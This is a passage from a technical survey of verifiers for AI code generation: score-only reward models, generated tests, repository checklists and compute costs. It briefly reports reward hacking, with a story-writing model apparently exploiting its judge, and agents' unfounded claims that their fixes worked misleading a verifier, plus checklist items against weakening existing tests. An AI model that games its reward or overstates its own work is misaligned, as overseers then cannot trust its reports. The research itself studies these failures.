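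The benefit of stricter labels is less clear. AceCodeRM's training counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of the tests. When Zhu and colleagues tried a similar rule with a 70% threshold, the smaller coder's average on DeepCoder fell from 38.56% to 37.94%. Most of that drop came from MBPP, while the results on CodeContests and Codeforces improved.

Tests are still needed to train the reward model, but the model saves work because a team can run tests on one collection of problems and then score programs for problems that have none. The model will be less reliable on code unlike its training programs, and measuring how much less requires more tests or human judgement. No test measures readability, so Themis relies on human edits and on language models' judgements of what each edit was for.

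CodeRM-NT is the clearest exception among the models built to judge correctness. (It is unrelated to the test generator CodeRM-8B.) *CodeRM-NT* (Xia, Zhang and Sun, 2026) collects the model's training rewards through a tree search that explores many ways of writing a program, and a language model judges the results in place of tests. The model card on Hugging Face compares CodeRM-NT with generated unit tests as a reward for training five coding models. All five had higher average scores when trained with CodeRM-NT, by 0.1 to 1.0 points. Of the 30 benchmark results, 19 were higher with CodeRM-NT, eight were higher with the tests and three were ties. The comparison does not include verified tests like DeepCoder's. The results show that a reward model can learn about correctness without executed tests, but CodeRM-NT's labels came from a language model judge, which is normally a generative verifier.

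## Combining scores with written checks

Tests and scores tend to go wrong in different ways. Counting passed tests often leaves programs tied, as it did with the median programs P1 and P2, which each passed four of six. A score almost always separates two programs, but it may depend on something other than whether the code works. Some researchers therefore combine tests with scores, mostly in systems that fix issues in real software repositories.

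### Adding a score to a count of passes

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent and had it attempt each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified 26 times. Each attempt produced a patch, a set of edits to the repository. A single attempt resolved 34.4% of the issues. At least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4% of the issues, the most that any method of selecting one patch per issue could achieve.

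A testing agent explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests for the issue. The system also runs regression tests, which the repository's developers wrote earlier to check that existing features work. A patch that does worse on the regression tests than the best patch gets 0, and any other patch gets one point for each generated test it passes. Separately, a single-token verifier reads the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning and the output of its commands, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The system keeps only the patches with the highest scores and ranks them by

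combined score = generated tests passed + verifier's score

Since passes are whole numbers, the verifier's score can only break ties within the shortlist. Suppose patches A, B and C pass 6, 7 and 8 tests and have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. If the shortlist keeps the two highest-scoring patches, C drops out although it passed the most tests. Adding passes and scores then puts B ahead of A by 7.7 to 6.9. Dropping C limits the damage when a faulty test favours a bad patch.

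| Method of selection | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| None, one attempt | 34.4 |
| Verifier's score alone | 42.8 |
| Generated and regression tests alone | 43.7 |
| Score with regression tests only | 47.4 |
| Score with all tests, no shortlist | 49.8 |
| Score with all tests and the shortlist | 51.0 |

Combining the score with tests clearly works better than using either alone. But more than half of the gain over the score alone came from regression tests that people had already written, and the generated tests added the last 3.6 points. Generating more tests was still a better use of compute than making more attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent raised it to 49.3% and usually took less compute.

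### Why tests tie and scores mislead

For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests separated correct patches from incorrect ones. Many tests passed on the original, faulty code, so they had not reproduced the bug. Many others failed even on the correct patch, usually because the test itself crashed. Under the strict definition Jain and colleagues use, a test that passes a correct patch and rejects ten wrong ones does not count if it also passes an eleventh wrong one, so the 20% figure probably understates how useful the tests were. They also found "toxic" tests, which a wrong patch passes and every correct patch fails. These were rare overall but made up as many as 10% of the tests for a few issues.

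To find out what the score depends on, they trained the verifier again with parts of the record missing.

| What the verifier reads | Correct verdicts (%) | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8 | 42.8 |
| Patch and record without the agent's reasoning | 68.8 | 41.4 |
| Patch only | 68.0 | 37.6 |

The verifier did much worse when it saw only the patch, even though the patch alone determines whether the issue is fixed. Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies on the agent's account of its own work. In one failed attempt that the verifier accepted, it gave the most weight to the agent's claims that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases. Training rewards a verifier for using any clue that predicts the label, and successful agents probably make such claims more often than unsuccessful ones. However, these claims mislead the verifier when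 an agent mistakenly believes its fix works.

The experiment supports this only in part, because the record also contains the output of programs the agent ran, which is evidence about the patch. Removing the agent's reasoning accounts for most of the loss in correct verdicts but only 1.4 of the 5.2 points lost in selection, so the rest of the record mattered more for choosing a patch.

### A cheaper first filter

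Later systems use a similar workflow in four stages. A verifier scores every attempt and discards half, regression tests and then generated tests narrow down the rest, and the original scores determine which remaining attempt is chosen. Reading every attempt takes many tokens because each one can run to tens of thousands. *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that generating 16 attempts with an agent called DeepSWE-Preview takes about 850,000 tokens per issue and that checking them takes about 1,050,000.

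LatentSift replaces the first stage with the hidden states that the agent's own model computed while it was working. The system stores such states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts on other repositories. For each step of a new attempt, it finds the nearest stored state of each kind and calculates

margin = distance to nearest failure − distance to nearest success

A positive margin means the step looks more like past successes. Later steps count for more, since by then the agent has seen the results of its commands. LatentSift ranks the attempts separately on reasoning, commands and command output, and takes each attempt's worst rank. It averages that with the rank from a small linear scorer trained on the same past attempts, and keeps the top half of the attempts. The ordinary verifier then reads only the patches that pass the tests, about four per issue for the first two agents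 in the table.

| Agent | Issues resolved, original workflow (%) | Issues resolved, LatentSift (%) | Checking tokens per issue | Saving (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.26 | 60.06 | 1,035,000 → 392,000 | 62.1 |
| R2EGym-32B | 46.56 | 47.73 | 600,000 → 305,000 | 49.1 |
| CWM | 54.21 | 54.21 | 930,000 → 467,000 | 49.8 |

The savings are large, but selection improves only slightly. A gain of 0.8 points is four issues out of 500, and a smaller 14-billion-parameter agent lost 0.33 points. With R2EGym-32B, the original workflow with a different verifier reached 49.70%, about two points above LatentSift.

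The first filtering step may also be easy to do well. On DeepSWE-Preview, discarding half of the attempts at random left at least one correct attempt for 93.2% of the issues that had any, compared with 97.7% for LatentSift. With R2EGym-32B, keeping the attempts with the fewest steps led to 47.60%, almost the same as LatentSift, though this rule did worse on DeepSWE-Preview. Any filter that avoids rereading the attempts should save a similar number of tokens. LatentSift also needs access to the agent's hidden states, which companies that sell models through an API do not normally provide.

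The tests seem to matter more than the choice of filter. With 16 attempts, Jain and colleagues reported 49.4% for the R2EGym-32B agent, while Han and colleagues got 46.56% from the original workflow. The gap may exist because Han and colleagues generated one set of tests per issue, while Jain and colleagues sampled from the testing agent seven times.

### Scoring the tests

A score can also decide which generated tests are worth running. Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026), in *RM -RF*, trained a model to read a source file, its existing tests and one new test, and to answer three questions without running anything:

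- Will the tests compile and run without errors?
- Will the new test execute lines that the existing tests miss?
- Will it catch more seeded faults, which are small errors that a tool plants in the program on purpose?

The model is a fine-tuned language model with seven billion parameters, but it only fills in three true-or-false fields, so it works as a score-only model. Its training labels came from running the tests. On repositories it had not seen, its F1 scores were 0.69 for running, 0.76 for coverage and 0.63 for seeded faults. The average was 0.69, up from 0.59 before fine-tuning. On tests that newer models had written for a separate set of projects, its scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.71.

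That is accurate enough to choose which tests to run first, but not to replace running them. A filter that is right 70% of the time about both useful and useless tests would throw away 30% of the useful ones. If 36% of the tests in a batch are useful, 57% of those it keeps will be useful. If only 8% are useful, just 17% of those it keeps will be.

These starting shares are realistic. When Bruches and colleagues ran the tests, 36% of GPT-5's and 8% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's were useful, meaning that they ran correctly and improved either coverage or the detection of seeded faults. RM-RF predicted 33% for GPT-5 and 27% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Its overall estimate for GPT-5 was close, but its estimates for individual languages had large errors. It predicted 41% for Go, where the true share was 67%, and 27% for Java, where it was 7%. RM-RF was better at ranking the test-writing models than at estimating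 these shares, with an overall rank correlation of 0.74, but there were only six models to rank.

The model is appealing because it is fast. A larger version made predictions for all the samples in under three hours, while building the projects and running the tests took several days. Bruches and colleagues suggest using the predictions as a training reward but did not try it. A test can look useful by these measures even if its expected output is wrong, as in `median([1,2,3,4]) == 2` for the faulty median program.

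### Checklists written for one repository

A written check doesn't have to be a program. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, have an agent explore the repository and write a checklist for the issue. Its items ask whether the edits are in the right place and no larger than necessary, whether they meet the requirements, whether they avoid cheating (such as weakening existing tests), and whether the code should behave correctly when run. Each item has a weight *w* from 1 to 3. A language model then reads each patch and marks every item *s* as 1 or 0, without running the code:

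score = sum of (w × s) / sum of w

If a checklist has items with weights 3, 3, 2 and 1, a patch that fails only the item with weight 2 scores 7/9, or 0.78. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists and GPT-5 marked the patches. The verifiers did not see the agents' records, because Jain and colleagues had found that such records could mislead verifiers. The table shows the percentage of issues resolved when each method chose among 16 patches.

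| Method | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6 | 39.6 |
| Generated tests | 33.6 | 49.0 |
| GPT-5 scoring the patch directly | 37.1 | 50.2 |
| Checklist | 40.6 | 54.2 |
| Perfect choice | 51.4 | 65.6 |

Checklists were also cheaper than tests, at $0.29 per issue compared with $0.52. They led direct scoring by 3.5 to 4 points, but each result has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead is promising but not certain. The direct scores came from a prompted model rather than one trained on many labelled attempts, as SWE-RM was. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that adding the checklist's score to test results can work better than either alone.

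In one of their examples, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when a user saved a figure that contained a smaller inset plot. A patch stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero, and it passed the official tests. The checklist required the inset to keep its position and size, so the patch scored badly. However, another item required the patch to set a particular attribute in a particular function, so a correct fix written another way would lose points.

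Among patches that passed the official tests but got low checklist scores, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed items as useful criticism and 46% as redundant, too prescriptive or mistaken. So when a patch passes good tests but fails a checklist item, that item is only slightly more likely to be useful than not. Even the developers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 on Claude's checklists.

*SWE-World* (2026) is closer to ordinary testing. Its verifier writes a predicted test report and then judges the patch. Choosing among eight attempts with this verifier raised the share of issues resolved from 55.0% to 68.2%, while the older R2E-Gym verifier reached 59.4% on the same attempts. The SWE-World verifier is also larger, with 32 billion parameters to R2E-Gym's 14 billion, so the written report may not explain the whole difference.

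### Writing reasons only when the score is unsure

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, use one model as both a quick judge and a critic. It compares two answers, A and B, and first computes the probability of each token it could output next. The system then calculates two measures of confidence:

preference confidence = |p(A) − p(B)|

token confidence = average of −log p over the 20 most probable other tokens

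Low preference confidence means the model barely favors one option over the other. Low token confidence means it gives noticeable probability to tokens other than "A" and "B", which also suggests uncertainty. If both measures fall below their thresholds, the system adds the word "tie" to the prompt, and the model writes out its reasons before choosing. Otherwise, the system keeps the quick choice. Each threshold is that measure's average over the training examples that the model judged correctly.

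On three benchmarks of paired answers, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 84.3% with this rule, 84.2% when it always wrote reasons and 77.6% when it never did. Compared with always writing reasons, the rule saved 22.5% of the tokens and 27.1% of the time. It saved 39% of the tokens on RewardBench but only 6% on JudgeBench, where the comparisons are harder and the model was more often unsure. The rule might therefore save little on hard programming problems. The benchmarks also cover subjects other than code. The model compares only two answers at a time, so choosing one of 16 programs would take at least 15 comparisons.

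The model was usually right when it chose without writing reasons. It made 5,687 comparisons this way and got 214 wrong. Writing reasons would have corrected only 64 of those errors.

### The division of labour and its costs

In most of these designs, a generator writes the check, and a score or the result of running the code determines how much the check counts. R2E-Gym uses scores to choose which patches the tests rank, and RM-RF could be used to choose which tests to run. During training, ExecuCritic and SWE-RM, from Shum and colleagues, combine a learned score with test results. In mathematics, where there is usually no program to run, researchers combine scores with majority votes.

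One argument against combining scores with written checks is that every extra part uses compute and can fail. Checking patches took more tokens than generating them in the original DeepSWE-Preview workflow. Without further training, Qwen3-32B wrote a usable checklist for only 74.6% of issues. A better single verifier may also remove much of the benefit of combining. Skywork-Reward-V2, a score-only model with the same base as the fast-and-slow model, averaged 83.2% on the same three benchmarks, though it was trained on far more data.

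Another objection is that two checks from one base model may make the same mistakes. Wu and colleagues' results allow a rough test of this, because their quick and reasoned judgements come from one model. If the errors were independent, the share of comparisons that both kinds of judgement got wrong would be the product of their error rates.

| Benchmark | Quick choice wrong (%) | Reasoned choice wrong (%) | Both wrong if independent (%) | Both wrong in fact (%) |
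|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 12.4 | 7.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| RM-Bench | 19.8 | 12.0 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| JudgeBench | 35.4 | 27.9 | 9.9 | 9.7 |

On two of the benchmarks, the errors coincided about as often as chance would predict. On RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge detects small mistakes despite differences in style, they coincided three times as often. A shared base model can therefore lead to shared errors, though it does not always do so.

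The risk is greater in R2E-Gym, where the agent, the test generator and the verifier all come from Qwen2.5-Coder, so one misreading of an issue could affect the patch, the tests and the score together. Combining the two verifiers adds 7 points, which shows that they do not share all their errors. For another 13% of the issues, the system had a correct patch but chose a wrong one. Jain and colleagues do not report how often the tests and the score both favored the wrong patch in those cases.

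## Which verifier is more accurate for its cost

Ranking programs or rewarding a coding model requires only a score, so a written critique is worth the extra compute for these uses only if it improves the ranking or reward. GenRM's modest lead over a score-only verifier was in mathematics, so we can't tell from it whether critiques are worth the compute for code.

### Ranking right and wrong programs

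*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) directly compared generated tests with score-only reward models on code, using ranking tasks built from existing benchmarks. GPT-4o wrote many programs for each problem, sometimes when asked for a correct solution and sometimes when asked for a "somewhat incorrect" one. The researchers ran every program on the benchmark's own tests and recorded the share of tests it passed. For each problem they kept five programs, always including a correct one, with shares spread as evenly as possible between the lowest and 100%. The shares are fairly reliable because HumanEval+ averages 764 tests per problem and MBPP+ averages 109.

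A verifier then has to reproduce this order. Each language model wrote ten tests per problem, and the number of tests each program passed determined the model's ranking. Each reward model scored the five programs directly. The table shows, in percent, how often each verifier put the best program first and how often it put the worst last. Random guessing would give 20% on each measure.

| Verifier | Best first, HumanEval+ | Worst last, HumanEval+ | Best first, MBPP+ | Worst last, MBPP+ |
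|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 71.2 | 73.8 | 60.1 | 68.3 |
| AceCodeRM-7B, score-only | 68.3 | 62.8 | 70.9 | 40.5 |
| Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 79.1 | 80.7 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| AceCodeRM-32B, score-only | 77.4 | 53.5 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
| Tests by o3-mini, a reasoning model | 88.2 | 84.0 | 79.9 | 80.1 |

Among models of equal size, neither kind of verifier was consistently better at finding the best program. Tests led by two or three points on HumanEval+, and scores led by six to eleven points on MBPP+. The highest results came from tests written by o3-mini, but Ficek and colleagues did not compare them with a score-only model built from an equally strong reasoning model, or measure what the tests cost.

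Tests ranked the incorrect programs much more accurately than scores did. For the two 32-billion-parameter models, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.83 for tests and 0.68 for scores on HumanEval+, and 0.72 and 0.57 on MBPP+. The benchmark favours tests, because the true order comes from test results, and ten generated tests are a small sample of the same measurement. It is also debatable whether a program that passes more tests is always better, since one that fails every test may need only a one-character repair.

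The order of the wrong programs matters mainly in training, where one argument for scores is that they can still rank eight programs that all fail. AceCodeRM's weak ordering casts some doubt on that argument, although the later CodeScaler was a much better training reward. How well a verifier orders programs may also indicate its general quality. *Aletheia* (2026) tested 21 trained code verifiers on choosing among 16 programs, and Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, best predicted success for the smallest and largest models.

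Writing more tests helped strong models most. With DeepSeek-R1, going from 5 tests to 25 raised the share of best programs found from 78.4% to 91.6% on HumanEval+ and from 69.1% to 80.3% on MBPP+. A smaller reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing on HumanEval+ from writing more than 10 tests, getting 78.2% with 10 and 77.6% with 25.

In experiments by Ficek and colleagues, every model that was shown a candidate program wrote less useful tests than it did without one, because the tests tended to match the program's behavior even when the program was wrong and the prompt warned against this. For a model without special training, writing one set of tests from the problem alone is therefore more accurate and takes less compute than writing a separate set for each candidate.

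### Turning written judgements into rewards

A reward must be a number, and a generative verifier's judgement may lose much of its value when converted into one. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a score-only model and a generative one from the same three-billion-parameter language model and the same 40,500 human preferences. The generative model reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. It was clearly better at picking the preferred answer on two benchmarks, but it also learned from written explanations accompanying the preferences, which the score-only model did not receive.

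The generative model lost most of this lead when it was used to provide rewards for training. Wang and colleagues had it compare each sampled answer with a reference answer, and used the probability it gave the sampled answer as the reward. A model trained on these rewards won 31.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval2, a set of open-ended requests, against 30.5% for one trained on rewards from the score-only model. With eight-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 35.8% and 33.2%, but the score-only reward gave better results on three of the other four benchmarks.

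Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to extreme probabilities. The verdict is usually settled by the time the model has written its reasoning, so the final token gets a probability close to 0 or 1. In a similar model that judged one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9. If three good answers receive 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, the differences may be noise, but GRPO would still turn them into full-sized updates.

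Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction, ignores the probabilities and uses only the winner of each comparison. In one version, the generative model compares every pair among eight sampled answers, and each answer earns 0.1 for every win. In the other, it compares each answer with eight fixed reference answers, called anchors, and counts the wins. The model can also judge each pair eight times and take the majority verdict. The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter reward models.

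| Source of reward | Training time (hours) | AlpacaEval2 wins (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Score-only model | 8.2 | 33.2 |
| Generative model, probabilities | 10.5 | 35.8 |
| Generative model, wins against other samples | 13.2 | 38.7 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors | 10.6 | 39.4 |
| Generative model, wins against anchors, eight votes | 11.8 | 41.3 |

The method in the last row scores eight points higher than the score-only model and takes 44% longer to train, which is worth the extra time. Extra judgements alone do not explain the ranking methods' gain over the probability method. In the three-billion-parameter setting, the probability method reached at most 32.8% when it could make as many judgements as the ranking methods, which reached 36.4% and 35.8%. Wang and colleagues say that anchors reduce the number of comparisons, which is harder to explain because eight answers form only 28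 pairs, while comparing eight answers with eight anchors takes 64 comparisons.

Wang and colleagues also did not try ranking the answers by the score-only model's scores and rewarding each answer by its rank, which would take no further judgements. Some of the improvement may therefore come from using ranks rather than written reasoning. None of the benchmarks tested programming.

### When the more accurate judge gives worse rewards

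Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a case where written reasoning made a judge more accurate but a worse source of rewards. They trained judges to choose the better of two short stories. An answer-only judge gives its choice immediately, which makes it close to a score-only model, while a reasoning judge writes its reasons first. A separate 32-billion-parameter reference model, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the judges' training data and later rated the stories.

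Reasoning judges agreed with the reference more often than answer-only judges at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Raychev and colleagues then used the judges' choices to train models that write stories. In seven of eight settings, however, the model trained with an answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating. The average lead over all eight was 126 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three.

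More training could also make a judge less useful. One reasoning judge agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version trained a better story-writing model. In another run, the story-writing model's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the reference fell from 803 to 502. The ratings are on separate scales, but their movement in opposite directions suggests that the model was exploiting weaknesses in the judge.

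Saturated probabilities, the explanation given in *RRC*, could not have caused this problem because the training method here used only the winner of each comparison. Raychev and colleagues suggest that reasoning learned on human stories may become unreliable as the model's own stories change, but they did not test this.

These results don't establish that reasoning itself is harmful. The answer-only judges were trained by imitation and the reasoning judges by reinforcement learning, so the two groups differed in more than their output. The reference was also an answer-only model from the same family, and may have shared the answer-only judges' preferences. When a different model compared the best stories from two settings, it chose those from answer-only training in 42 of 80 cases, which could easily be chance. The top-rated stories also varied little, and in one setting 94% of those from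 answer-only training had the same opening line.

There is stronger evidence that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed benchmark poorly predicts how well it works in training, because Shum and colleagues saw something similar with single-token verifiers for software agents. A team choosing a reward for training a coding model should therefore compare verifiers in short training runs and use trusted tests to check the programs that the trained models write.

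### The cost of checking 32 answers

Montgomery and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of cost, giving score-only and generative verification equal budgets for writing and checking answers. Their score-only verifier had 1.5 billion parameters. The generative verifier was Heimdall, which Shi and Jin built in 2025 from the same 32-billion-parameter model that wrote the answers.

The score was not used only by itself. Montgomery and colleagues also combined it with a vote, by grouping the answers that agree and giving each group the value

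value = mean score − 0.5 × ln(N) / (n + 1)

where *N* is the total number of answers and *n* is the number in the group. With 32 answers, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that occurs once and 0.11 for one that occurs 15 times. A lone answer can still win, but its score has to be 0.76 higher than the larger group's average. This limits the damage when the verifier gives a very high score to a rare wrong answer.

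The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly. GPQA consists of science questions, and the other two sets are mathematics.

| Method | AIME2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Highest score among 32 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote among 32 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Score and vote combined | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Most of the accuracy on AIME2025 came from the vote. The score alone was worse than the vote on both mathematics sets, and adding it to the vote gained between 0.8 and 2.5 points across the three sets. That gain is still worthwhile because scoring takes so little compute. The next table shows the average compute per AIME2025 question, measured in arithmetic operations and in time on one H100 graphics processor.

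| Step, for 32 answers | Operations | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1,434 |
| Scoring each answer | 4.1 × 10^14 | 1.7 |
| One written check of each answer | 3.1 × 10^16 | not reported |
| Two written checks of each answer | about 6.2 × 10^16 | 3,424 |

Scoring added 2% to the number of operations, while one round of written checks took more operations than generating the answers. With one check per answer, written verification remained less accurate than the combined score and vote for the same number of operations, even with 128 answers. With two checks per answer, it matched the combined method at 2.2 × 10^16 operations and was more accurate beyond that. That many operations is enough for about 34 scored answers, or for eight or nine answers with two written checks each. Heimdall therefore needed far fewer answers to reach the same accuracy, but smaller compute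 budgets left it too few to choose from.

The paper's headline figure exaggerates the difference. Montgomery and colleagues report that scoring with a vote was 15.3 points more accurate than written verification at a time limit of 13.8 minutes. According to their timings, it took that long to write one answer and check it twice, so written verification had only one answer to choose from. The lead fell to 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes, which was enough time for four answers, and disappeared at 22.5 minutes.

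Model size accounts for most of the difference in compute. One round of written checks used 76 times as many operations as scoring, but Heimdall has 21 times as many parameters as the score-only model, and operations grow roughly in proportion to parameters. The additional text accounts for the remaining factor of three or four. A score-only model as large as Heimdall would need about 9 × 10^15 operations to score 32 answers, nearly half as many as it takes to write them, and it might be more accurate than the small one. The experiment shows that a small scorer is accurate for the compute it uses, but not whether scores or written checks are more accurate when the models are the same size.

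Written verification can also compare poorly with majority voting, which uses no verifier. Montgomery and colleagues cite an analysis by Singhi and colleagues in which written verification needed up to eight times as much compute as majority voting to reach the same accuracy, and was only slightly more accurate with 128 times as much.

### Why programs cannot vote directly

Majority voting works for mathematics because each solution ends in a short answer that a system can extract and match. A program has no such answer, and correct programs for the same problem rarely have identical text.

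The system can instead vote based on the programs' behaviour, by running them all on the same inputs and grouping those that return the same outputs. Suppose there are five candidates for the median task. Two are correct, two return the lower middle element of an even-length list, and one never sorts the list. This table shows their outputs for two inputs.

| Candidates | [3,1,2] | [1,2,3,4] |
|---|---|---|
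| Two correct programs | 2 | 2.5 |
| Two that return the lower middle element | 2 | 2 |
| One that never sorts | 1 | 2.5 |

With only the first input, four programs agree, and two of them are wrong. The second input splits these four into two pairs, and a score could then break the tie. A vote on programs therefore depends on the quality of its inputs, which a score-only model cannot write. As a result, combining a score with a vote, the best low-compute method for mathematics, needs an extra component to write the inputs when applied to code.

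The inputs do not need expected outputs, so older software tools can supply them. CodeT groups programs similarly, by the tests they pass. An input is useful only if correct and incorrect programs produce different outputs for it. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a verifier trained to write such inputs. With either 8 or 64 candidates, it chose correct programs more often than every method it was compared with, and its lead was largest on difficult problems. Training the verifier was worthwhile there, although the methods were not compared at equal compute.

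The compute needed also differs for code. A critic has to write about each candidate separately, but one set of tests or inputs serves all of them, so the compute spent writing it falls per candidate as the number of candidates grows. Running the tests still takes time for every program. CodeScaler chose among eight programs in about a tenth of the time that CURE needed to write and run its tests. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) roughly estimates that scoring 42,496 programs with CodeScaler took two to three hours on one GPU, while running existing tests on them took 250 to 400 hours of CPU time, or four to six hours with 64 parallel processes. A GPU hour usually costs far more than a CPU hour, so the difference in money is smaller than the difference in hours.

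Here, scoring a program took an estimated fifth to half as much GPU time as writing it, compared with 2% of the operations in the AIME2025 mathematics experiment. The scorer had eight billion parameters, while the coder had three billion and wrote programs averaging about 750 tokens. When programs are short and the coder is small, a team may do better to use some of its scoring compute for more candidates or a few good tests.

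## Whether generated tests are right

A few wrong expected outputs do little harm when a system only ranks programs by the number of tests they pass. They do much more harm when a single failed test blocks a program or reduces its training reward to 0, or when a team keeps the tests and runs them on later versions of the code.

### Where an expected output comes from

In software engineering, the oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing what a program should return. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models write expected outputs or judge outputs directly. It sorts the studies by the evidence that would be used to defend a verdict. Its example is a function that identifies leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year.

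| Source of authority | Why the test expects `False` for 1900 | What the test cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The written rule excludes 1900. | Errors and gaps in the rule |
| Existing code | The function currently returns `False`. | Faults the function already has |
| Reference program | A separate program returns `False`. | Faults that both programs share |
| Earlier version | The previous version returned `False`. | Faults in the previous version |
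| Person | A reviewer says so. | The reviewer's mistakes |
| The model's own knowledge | The model learned it in training. | The model's misconceptions |
| General signs of failure | It expects no particular value and only checks for a crash. | Wrong answers returned normally |

Any of the first six sources can produce the same line of test code, so the test alone isn't enough to judge how far to trust it. Just over half of the studies used no specification. Mughal and Bilal consider some sources more defensible than others, but they did not measure error rates. They also note that a poor specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested reference program. A reference program is weaker evidence if it isn't independent. The weakest evidence of this kind is agreement among several programs written by one model, which rStarCoder uses to get its expected outputs.

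A test can be right but too weak to catch wrong code. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function returns its list in order. Every correct sorting function passes, but so does one that loses half of the list.

### Tests written from faulty code

Suppose a programmer forgets the exception for centuries:

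```python
def is_leap_year(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

If `is_leap_year` wrongly returns `True` for 1900, a model that bases its tests on the code will write `is_leap_year(1900) == True`. This test passes now and will fail only when somebody corrects the function. Many test-writing tools make this outcome more likely because they keep a test only if it passes on the current code. They rewrite or discard the correct test, `is_leap_year(1900) == False`, because it fails. The remaining tests either miss the fault or pass only because of it.

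Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often each happens. They took 145 past code changes from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and made 60,780 faulty versions by small edits such as replacing one comparison with another. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could catch when it also saw the correct code. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code from before the change, the faulty code and the differences between them, and allowed it up to six turns to write a test that passed and covered the changed lines. They also kept tests that still failed after the last turn, to see what is lost by the usual practice of discarding them.

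| What the test does | On the faulty code | On the correct code | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | fails | passes | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Requires the fault | passes | fails | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Misses the fault | passes | passes | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Is wrong about both | fails | fails | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error, and the generated test passed only if the call raised that error. A normal tool would keep the tests that passed on the faulty code, but 11% to 29% of them passed only because of the fault. Only 11% to 14% of the tests that failed had detected the fault, so a tool that reported every failure as a bug would raise many false alarms.

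These error rates are specific to this experiment. Every change contained a fault that the project's own tests had missed, and the model had no description of what the change was supposed to do. The faults were also artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious.

Charoosaei and colleagues then took the tests that required a fault and ran them on later versions of each project, with the fault still in place. Between 83% and 91% of these tests still required the fault at the end, and nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the faulty code. This persistence is unsurprising, since nobody corrected the tests in the simulation. More worryingly, the developers' own tests would have caught the fault at some later point in only 36% of cases in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

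A task description helps, but less if the model also sees the faulty code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write ten programs for each task in three Python benchmarks. For each model and task, they kept the wrong program that failed the fewest of the benchmark's tests, and left out programs that failed more than half. The model then wrote tests either from the task description in a new session or in a conversation that already contained the faulty program. A test counted as detecting a fault only if the faulty program failed it and the reference program passed it. The tests detected about 25% of the faults when written in a new session and 14% when the conversation contained the faulty program.

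Models that saw both the description and the faulty code detected 9 to 18 percentage points fewer faults than they did with the description alone. They did only about 2 points better than with the code alone, so they seem to have relied mainly on the code. Having them reason step by step, check their own tests or write more tests did not close the gap. Line coverage was above 95% whether or not models saw the faulty code. Tests written from the description alone often had fewer inputs that made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, but they still detected more faults. The likely problem is therefore the tests' expected outputs, although Konstantinou and colleagues did not check them directly.

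Ficek and colleagues had already found that showing a model the candidate program caused the same harm, but ATGen learned to write mostly valid tests even when it could see the faulty program.

Even the tests written from the description alone missed three-quarters of these deliberately difficult faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly reports that generated tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when the model received inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the correct behaviour.

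### Tests written from a precise specification

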